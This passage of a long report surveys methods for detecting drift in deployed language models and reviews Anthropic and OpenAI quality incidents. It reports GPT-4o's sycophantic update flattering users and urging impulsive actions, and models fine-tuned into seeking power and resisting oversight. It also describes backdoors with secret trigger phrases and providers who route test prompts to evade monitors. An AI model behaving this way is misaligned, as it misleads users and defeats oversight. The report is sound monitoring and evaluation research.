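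The method cost $2.20 a year for a full test every hour and reached an AUC of 0.9, or 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The best version of model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. The team tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 from a Mistral model to a different, larger one. This confirmation is better evidence than the logprob study obtained, but the other seven changes remain unconfirmed.

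### A harmless change that raises an alarm

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, converts the answers into numerical vectors, and measures how far they are from the baseline answers. The monitor declares a change once the combined evidence from successive rounds is strong enough. In December 2025, it raised an alarm for an endpoint of the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier.

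This detection was correct in that the outputs had changed. It was probably not useful to a customer worried about safety, although the paper does not measure whether the answers got better or worse. The size of the signal is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. In controlled tests, the monitor immediately detected a switch between two programs for running the same model, but it needed 18 hourly rounds to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

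Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that harmless settings can also make a test report a difference when the model is the same. Their test compares how often a model picks each option in five simple choices, such as numbers or colours, and uses 250 requests at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048. It distinguished 16 current models from one another very well. But it almost always reported a difference when DeepSeek Flash received an extra instruction, such as to answer in lower case. The team classed changes such as new personas and near-zero temperatures as large, but some large changes never triggered the test for DeepSeek Flash or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

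Testers can reduce false alarms by including harmless variations in the baseline, but this makes the test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Its baseline covers 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts and numerical precision, and the alarm threshold is set high enough to allow for all of them. With a threshold set this way, model equality testing using 200 requests had no power to detect a substitute that answered 10% of requests.

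The paper's own method does better by first adjusting for shifts that affect all the answers, then counting individual answers that remain very improbable under the advertised model. When the main substitutes answered 10% of requests, the method detected them with a power of 0.33 to 1.00, depending on the model and the type of request. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When the substitute answered only 5% of requests, power fell below 0.30 in three of the four main settings. The method also requires a local copy of the advertised model, so it can't test closed models such as GPT-4.1.

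### A dangerous change that does not

Suppose an attacker alters the serving software so that a model drops its safety rules whenever a request contains a secret phrase but handles all other requests as before. A test that sends "x" or 25 passages from Wikipedia would find no difference, however often it ran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a passed test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

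Using real requests as prompts would help only a little. If the change affects one request in 10,000, a random set of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including an affected one. Repeating the same 25 every week doesn't improve that chance, but drawing 25 new ones each week raises it to about 12% over a year. Even then, a single odd answer would probably not change the average noticeably.

These tests are more likely to detect an attack if the attacker fine-tunes the model itself, because fine-tuning for one purpose tends to change answers to unrelated prompts too. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia text. For the same reason, a prompt as arbitrary as "x" can work. But LoRA weakens this effect, and none of the altered models in Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark contained a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase,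 so these tests might not detect one. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model.

### A cheap alarm before a full evaluation

Because a low-cost test cannot distinguish a change in hardware from a change that creates a new risk, Chauvin and colleagues propose using logprob tracking to decide when to investigate further. In such a two-stage design, the team runs the full evaluation once at the start and stores the results, because the old model may be gone when an alarm goes off. It then runs the low-cost test every hour or every day. After an alarm, it checks that the change persists, repeats the full evaluation and compares the results with the stored ones. If the changed model is acceptable, its outputs become the new baseline. Such an alarm might have dated the change in GPT-4.1 that Facchini discovered only after a year.

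The 37 suspected changes in the logprob study came from 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a team that ran a full evaluation after each suspected change would run about as many as under an annual schedule, but soon after a change instead of up to a year later. For the provider Fireworks, the rate was 2.2 per endpoint per year. This approach does not work for very unstable endpoints. Leshin and colleagues found that one model at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm in nearly every round in November 2025, which would have required several full evaluations a day.

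The team finds a harmful change only if both the alarm and the evaluation detect it. If the alarm catches 90% of such changes and the evaluation catches 80% of those, the team finds 72%. Changes that don't trigger the alarm, such as the one with the secret phrase, don't lead to an evaluation, so the team still needs some full evaluations on a fixed schedule. The evaluation must also cover the behaviour that changed, because the alarm doesn't show which behaviour that is. Measuring how much a particular disposition has changed requires a separate set of questions.

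The low-cost test also bypasses everything a company has built around the model. In 2025, altered system prompts changed Grok's replies on the platform X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the alterations and a bad update for the third. A test that queried the model directly through xAI's API would not be expected to detect these changes.

The alarm also cannot detect a shift in the inputs, because its prompts are fixed. In the earlier example of an assistant whose users brought harder problems, the error rate nearly doubled, but the model had not changed, so the alarm would not have triggered the full evaluation. A team that wants to catch such a decline needs a second trigger based on its users' requests, such as the share of hard questions. The evaluation that follows should use recent requests with known answers.

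## A fixed question battery with a stated sensitivity

To find out whether an alarm means that a model has become more likely to help with a crime, for example, evaluators need questions about that behaviour and an estimate of the smallest change those questions can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University released as a preprint in October 2026, describes such a battery of questions. A "disposition" is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan checked that the battery registers no change when nothing has changed, then tested it on changes produced in known doses.

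### Questions and paired answers

Each stem in the battery is a question about one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem, so that the result would depend less on its exact wording. Thirty stems (180 paraphrases) concern self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Another thirty concern whether the model accepts human oversight. A third set contains 35 clearly harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, without paraphrases.

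A separate language model, the classifier, sorts the replies into categories, only one of which counts as aligned. On self-interest questions, a reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and declining is the aligned category. The aligned rate is the share of replies classified as aligned, and drift is the difference in aligned rate between two versions, in percentage points.

A model that answers one paraphrase of a stem badly will probably answer the other five badly too, so the six replies are not independent observations. In Kaplan's data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times what it would have been with independent replies. The confidence intervals therefore come from resampling whole stems, for the same reason that Facchini counted each founder's name as one observation.

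Both versions of a model answer the same questions, and Kaplan compares their answers question by question. If a and b are the two versions' scores on a question, the variance of the difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive when both versions do well on the same questions and badly on the rest. Subtracting it makes a paired comparison more precise than one that uses different questions for each version.

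### Two samples of the same model

In the null test, each version answers every question twice, and the evaluator compares the two samples. Both come from the same model, so the true difference is zero. The measured difference is also zero on average, even if the classifier is biased. If it wrongly marks a tenth of the good replies as misaligned, it does so in both samples, and the errors cancel.

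Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the differences averaged 0.6 points, though two samples of the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had already used this test to study techniques that make models cheaper to run. The study also included a technique that provably leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, apart from rounding, so any measured effect would have to come from chance or a fault in the experiment. During development, testing this technique exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

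The null test measures only how much answers vary within one session, but the unmodified model's readings also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Kaplan recommends running all versions on the same server. An evaluator who compares this year's served model with last year's usually can't do that, so they should repeat the null test on different days to learn how much the readings vary between sessions.

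### Drift in known doses

A battery that always read zero would pass the null test, so Kaplan also caused drift deliberately by fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

Each comparison used the version trained only on correct advice as its reference, because any fine-tuning can change a model. On Llama, training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points. If the original model had been the reference, that drop would also have been counted as an effect of the harmful advice.

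The battery clearly detected the largest dose. Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest 96.6% of the time after training on correct advice and 84.5% after training on harmful advice alone, a drift of 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17).

### The smallest change the battery would find

The minimum detectable change follows from two properties of the normal distribution. Let δ be the true change and SE the standard error of the measured difference, which is how much that difference would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the measurement with new stems. A two-sided test at the 5% level signals a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 SE from zero. The measurements scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 SE below it. To detect the change in 80% of attempts, δ must therefore lie 0.84 SE beyond the threshold:

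δ = 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE = 2.8 SE

The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of stems and s is the standard deviation of the differences between stems. Substituting this and solving for n gives

n = (2.8 s / δ)²

Halving δ quadruples n, so a battery that detects a change of 3.2 points with 30 stems would need 120 to detect a change of 1.6 points. With the same 30 stems, catching 95% of changes instead of 80% multiplies the minimum detectable change by 1.29, to about 4.1 points.

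The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest (30 stems) | Oversight (30 stems) | Harmful requests (35 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

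On self-interest, the battery is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on because that model gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 at 95% but 0.23 at Llama's 63%. Detecting a 5-point change on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request set is much less precise, and a model's compliance rate could rise by 10 percentage points without the test finding a significant change.

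Studies that report very low rates of misbehaviour need far more data. An evaluator needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power. Kaplan points out that a widely used evaluation of misaligned answers has only eight questions, so even thousands of replies to it are weak evidence of how a model answers other questions.

Kaplan split the variance of the self-interest comparisons by source to find out whether a better classifier would help. Scoring the same replies twice showed that the classifier contributed 2% to 16% of the variance, and the null test showed that the models' own randomness contributed 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences between versions that varied from question to question.

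Even where the classifier contributed 16% of the variance, a perfect classifier would lower the minimum detectable drift only from 3.2 to about 2.9 points (3.2 × √0.84). Adding six stems would achieve about the same. Spending on more questions therefore improves precision more than spending on a better classifier, provided that the classifier's errors are random and stay the same over time.

### What "no change" can hide

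A result that is not statistically significant can mean that the model hardly changed or that the test was too coarse to detect a change. To tell these apart, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the evaluator tests each side separately at the 5% level.

Two comparisons from the study showed no significant drift but had very different bounds. For Qwen with reasoning on, training on 75% harmful advice produced a drift of −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The bound is 2.9 points, so a large change in these answers is unlikely. With reasoning off, training on 25% harmful advice produced a drift of −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. The bound is 9.2 points, so the result is not evidence of safety.

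An equivalence bound is more convincing if the evaluators decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept. Kaplan did this in the earlier study of output quality, choosing 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. A 4-bit version of a model proved equivalent to the original within that limit, while 3-bit versions did not. In the drift study, the 5-point reference was a planning figure that Kaplan did not fix before the measurements. The 2.9-point bound also excludes variation between servers, which could be about as large.

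### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Kaplan gave the same fine-tuned versions the self-interest questions with reasoning on and with it off. The table shows their drift in percentage points and includes Llama, which has no separate reasoning phase, for comparison.

| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
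|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The version at 75% harmful advice drifted by 30.4 points with reasoning off, but an evaluator who tested it only with reasoning on would have detected no drift. On medical questions outside its training data, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

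The battery was most sensitive with reasoning on, but the change was almost absent from the answers it measured, so more questions would not have solved the problem.

The model's internal activations also suggest that training had changed it. Kaplan measured how far they had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, they had moved 71% of the way to those of the model trained only on harmful advice. Such measurements need a carefully chosen baseline, because training on correct advice had already moved the activations about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers on self-interest less aligned.

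A little reasoning suppressed most of the drift. In a separate experiment, the 75% version drifted by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to reduce the drift somewhat, though that result is less certain.

One explanation Kaplan considers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning may give the model's original safety training another chance to take effect. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would help to decide between these, but the study did not include this test. Reasoning also pushes every version towards a perfect score, and this ceiling explains part of the effect but can't account for most of a 30-point gap. There was little sign that the model was hiding bad intentions,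 since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version.

The treatment of unfinished replies also affected the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When a later experiment instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% version showed a statistically significant drift of 4.4 points. A baseline should therefore also record the rule for retries.

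The reassuring result applies to a company that always leaves reasoning on. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a model that passed the test could then behave quite differently even though its weights haven't changed. Testing both settings guards against this but requires roughly twice as many questions.

It is unclear how far the finding extends. Both models are small by current standards, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, not from a provider's update. The jump between 75% and 90% harmful advice is based on single training runs at the higher doses. Kaplan tested three dispositions, all in chat, so the results don't show what a model would do as an agent with tools. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test, so evaluation awareness could have hidden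 some drift, although the most test-like self-interest stems drifted no less than the others.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After an update, it gets ten questions right that it used to get wrong, and ten wrong that it used to get right. The score is still 80, but 20 answers have changed, and a customer who depended on one of the ten that are now wrong has a problem that the score doesn't show.

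Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed systems, propose a simple statistic for changes of this kind:

D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here g_t(x) is version t's outcome for request x, and D is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two successive versions. If u is the share of outcomes that improve and w the share that worsen, the net change is u − w, while D is u + w. In the example, the net change is zero and D is 20%.

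Abbas and colleagues intended the statistic for types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Used that way, it would not detect that an assistant had started giving the wrong dose of a medicine, because the assistant "answers" both times. They therefore recommend combining it with a measure of correctness. They also note that a value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the changes may be improvements.

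D also needs a null test, which the formula doesn't include. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs of the same model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, an unchanged model could appear to have changed on 32% of such questions. An evaluator should compare D between versions with D between two samples of the same version, as Chen and colleagues did in their opinion survey.

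By asking each question many times, evaluators can identify the individual questions on which a model's success rate changed between versions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions. They tested this rule by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times, and it produced no false changes.

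| Update and benchmark | Net change (points) | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine combinations of update and benchmark had both improvements and regressions. The shares are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The regressions in following instructions were also largely due to format, as were those in GPT-4's code in Chen and colleagues' study. With a more tolerant scoring rule, the 3.9-point fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shrank to 0.04 points.

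Running each question only once would have given a poor picture of these changes. Xu and Wu drew one run at random from each set of 50 and found 175 questions that went from right to wrong. According to the full data, only 87 of these had reliably worsened. The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 questions that had reliably worsened.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar problem with two small Llama models on about 2,000 questions. One run per question missed 42% of the changes that ten runs per question identified as reliable, and a quarter of the changes it reported were noise by that standard. The single runs used a temperature of 0 and the repeated runs used 0.7, which may explain some of the disagreement.

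Averaging over different dispositions can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested the fully harmful version of Qwen on seven dispositions. The overall aligned rate fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the rate for self-interest fell by about 18 points. That run had few questions on each disposition, and the later figure of 12 points from new stems is more reliable. Neither drop would have shown in the overall score.

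The drift figures for one disposition are also net figures, but the 1.2-point result with reasoning on does not appear to hide large changes in opposite directions. Real differences that varied from question to question contributed 0% of the variance in that comparison, and offsetting gains and losses would have raised that share.

### When the judge changes

A judge's errors affect both versions of a model, but they only partly cancel in the comparison, even if the judge never changes. Kaplan argues that they do cancel, and that a judge therefore need not be more capable than the model it scores. However, the study's classifier for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so a real rise of 10 points in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points. If the judge changes between two measurements, the errors no longer cancel, and the difference may have nothing to do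 with the model under test.

In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) at the retailer Target describe a monitoring system that uses OpenAI's model o3 to rate product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. The provider could replace the model behind that service without notice. They don't report such a replacement, but they found that ratings can be sensitive to a change in the judge's instructions. With instructions adapted to o3, the probability that GPT-5 would rate a good recommendation above a bad one fell from 0.84 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

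Nesen and colleagues compare each run with the average of the previous seven days. A warning is triggered if the mean score falls by 1.5 points or the share of recommendations with low scores rises by 15 percentage points. For slower changes, they compare the seven-day average with a 30-day average and warn if the gap reaches 1 point or 10 percentage points.

Moving baselines can miss a steady decline because they fall along with the scores. If the mean score fell by two points a month, the seven-day average would be only about 0.8 points below the 30-day average, and neither rule for the mean score would trigger a warning. The rules for low scores might still catch the decline. Nesen and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristics and have not yet measured the false-alarm rate or the detection delay.

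A fall in the ratings also doesn't show whether the recommendations got worse or the judge became stricter. To separate these, evaluators can keep the old replies and have the current judge score them again. Let y₀ and y₁ be the old and new replies, and J₀ and J₁ the average scores that the old and new judges give. Then

J₁(y₁) − J₀(y₀) = [J₁(y₁) − J₁(y₀)] + [J₁(y₀) − J₀(y₀)]

The left-hand bracket is the difference between the new and old replies when the new judge scores both. The right-hand bracket is the difference between the new and old judges' scores on the old replies. Suppose the aligned rate was 90% last year and is 84% now. If the new judge rates only 85% of last year's replies as aligned, the change of judge accounts for five points of the fall and the change in the model for one. This works even if the provider has retired the old model, as long as the evaluators kept its replies,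 which Kaplan recommends.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea continuously. People label a fixed set of examples, the anchors, before monitoring begins, and the current judge scores one of them at regular intervals. The product under test can't affect the anchors, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. If the alarm for the anchors goes off before the alarm for the product, or within a set number of cases after it, the verdict is that the judge changed.

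In one experiment, Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. But the method always identifies the judge as the cause when both alarms go off close together, so it can miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time. After such a result, the team should score the old and new replies again with a single judge.

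Comparing averages can miss changes in how a judge ranks items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and the judges changed in different ways. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which evaluators can largely correct by adjusting the scale. A new version may also rank the proposals in a different order. Adjusting the old scores cannot correct that, so evaluators have to score everything again.

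Mistral Small 3.2 had a more serious problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. Such a judge would score old and new replies almost the same, however much the model had changed. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on examples of known quality before using it, which takes about 200 calls. The examples should resemble the material the judge will score, because the same Mistral model could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews.

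Even a judge that has not changed can lose its agreement with people when the cases it scores change, for example through new user behaviour or new policies. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". Fixed anchors cannot reveal it, because the judge may still score those old examples accurately. To detect it, people have to keep labelling a sample of recent cases and comparing their labels with the judge's.

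## Quality faults that running tests missed at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, their products still got worse, and users were complaining before the companies' tests identified a problem. Both companies later gave detailed and often unflattering accounts of what had happened, but outsiders can't check most of them, and the companies rarely said how much worse the affected answers were.

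### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and offers it through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in this infrastructure that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
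| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error sent some short requests to servers meant for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so a user could get poor answers for a whole conversation.

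The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

A workaround for a precision problem had hidden the compiler bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration, because steps of the calculation that used different numerical precision could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then fixed the precision problem in August 2025 and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could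 work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. In a status notice quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August, to a single software rollout. Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output until 2 September. A load-balancing change on 29 August made the routing error much worse, but the engineers did not immediately connect the change with that day's spike in complaints.

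Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent that makes a syntax error may correct it on the next attempt and still pass the test, although a user would wait longer for the result.

### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes faults in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The faults were in the software around the model and did not affect the API, so low-cost tests of the API would not have detected them.

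| Change | Release | Reversal or fix | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change.

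The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. The new version should have deleted the old reasoning once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of its decisions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness had a similar flaw.

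The third change, a system prompt instruction, limited messages between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, after several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If a team runs enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but a drop in both models makes chance less likely. Anthropic removed the instruction, and doing so had little downside even if the drop was not real.

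Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems, and the company took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, pointed out that the public explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's incident was much shorter. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company considers a safety concern.

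OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The cause lay in training, where OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make responses more likely if they score well on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had explained the fault more simply, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

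Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the new training signal rewarded, and a model that flatters people to get good ratings will tend to do well on such a test.

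### How an average hides a fault

The tests missed these faults for several reasons. During the routing error, most requests still got normal answers, which diluted the effect on the average. Anthropic did not publish the size of the effect, so suppose a fault lowers an 80% pass rate by 20 points on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. An evaluator would need about 2,450 test requests before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, by the standard calculation for comparing two independent samples with a 5% false-alarm rate.

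When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 points. The fall is 20 times smaller, so the required sample is 400 times larger, about 980,000 requests per side. A company could run a benchmark of a few thousand questions every day and still have almost no chance of finding this fault.

Testing each group of servers separately removes most of the problem. On the faulty servers, the pass rate falls by the full 20 points, and about 80 requests per side are enough to detect it. The evaluator doesn't know which servers are faulty, so it has to test every group and use a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. With ten groups and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, that takes about 130 requests per group, or 1,300 per round.

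If test requests have to go through the normal routing, the evaluator can record which servers answered each one and compare the groups afterwards. Collecting 80 answers from servers that receive 0.8% of the traffic then takes about 10,000 requests. That is far more than testing those servers directly would need, but about a hundredth of the number needed when using only the overall average.

The tests also have to send each server the right kind of request. In Anthropic's case, the harm came from short requests sent to servers configured for long ones. An evaluator who tested those servers only with long requests might have found nothing wrong. The compiler bug would be even harder to catch with test requests, because it depended on batch size, and requests sent at a quiet hour might not produce the batches that triggered it.

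In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's programming agent Codex complained that it was getting worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team evaluated it separately on each type of hardware and found slight performance problems on some older machines. A statistical model relating users' continued use of Codex to the hardware and other factors gave some support to this result, and the team removed the machines. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

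A fault that affects few answers is much easier to detect when it leaves a mark that normal answers never have. If a fault put a stray Thai word into 0.8% of English answers, and healthy servers never did, a sample of 200 answers would have an 80% chance of including at least one affected answer. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the 2025 incident. The Codex team later traced a similar symptom, replies that switched language mid-sentence, to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests for unexpected characters cannot detect answers that are less intelligent but otherwise look normal.

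### Tests on a different set-up

The deletion bug in Claude Code got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a case an automated test would rarely include unless someone had thought of it. Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic was running a message-queuing experiment only on its internal version, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions.

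More test questions would not have helped, because the fault was largely absent from the set-up the staff were testing. A large enough sample can reveal a fault that is only diluted.

OpenAI tried to close this gap during its Codex investigation. It moved all employees to the same set-up as outside users and removed over 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for particular groups. Removing the flags reduced the number of feature combinations that users can have but testers may not.

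Even so, the investigation apparently missed a fault of this kind. The developer johnzfitch says in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security measure that ran only in the public release builds of Codex had been causing problems since the 1 October 2025 version. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. This is his own account, but it plausibly explains why tests on a development build could look normal.

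### Missing tests and overruled warnings

OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published principles for model behaviour discourage it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but the sycophantic model was harming people who had asked for nothing harmful. Running the existing tests every hour would still have missed the problem.

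The instruction to write shorter messages is a milder example. Anthropic did test coding quality before the release, but its initial evaluations were too narrow to reveal the drop. Testing changes individually can also miss faults, because a change that is harmless in the old version can do damage alongside others. OpenAI tested many adjustments this way before combining them. Anthropic later removed one line at a time from the finished prompt, which measures each line's effect in the presence of the rest.

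In two cases the companies went ahead despite a warning. In one, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something odd, and OpenAI now considers it a mistake to have given their impressions less weight than the test results. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many good releases a company would delay if it stopped whenever testers felt uneasy.

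Anthropic's tests had also shown that medium effort produced slightly worse results. The company made a decision about speed and quality that many users disliked, and a more sensitive test would have changed that decision only if it had measured a larger loss in quality.

### User complaints as a detection channel

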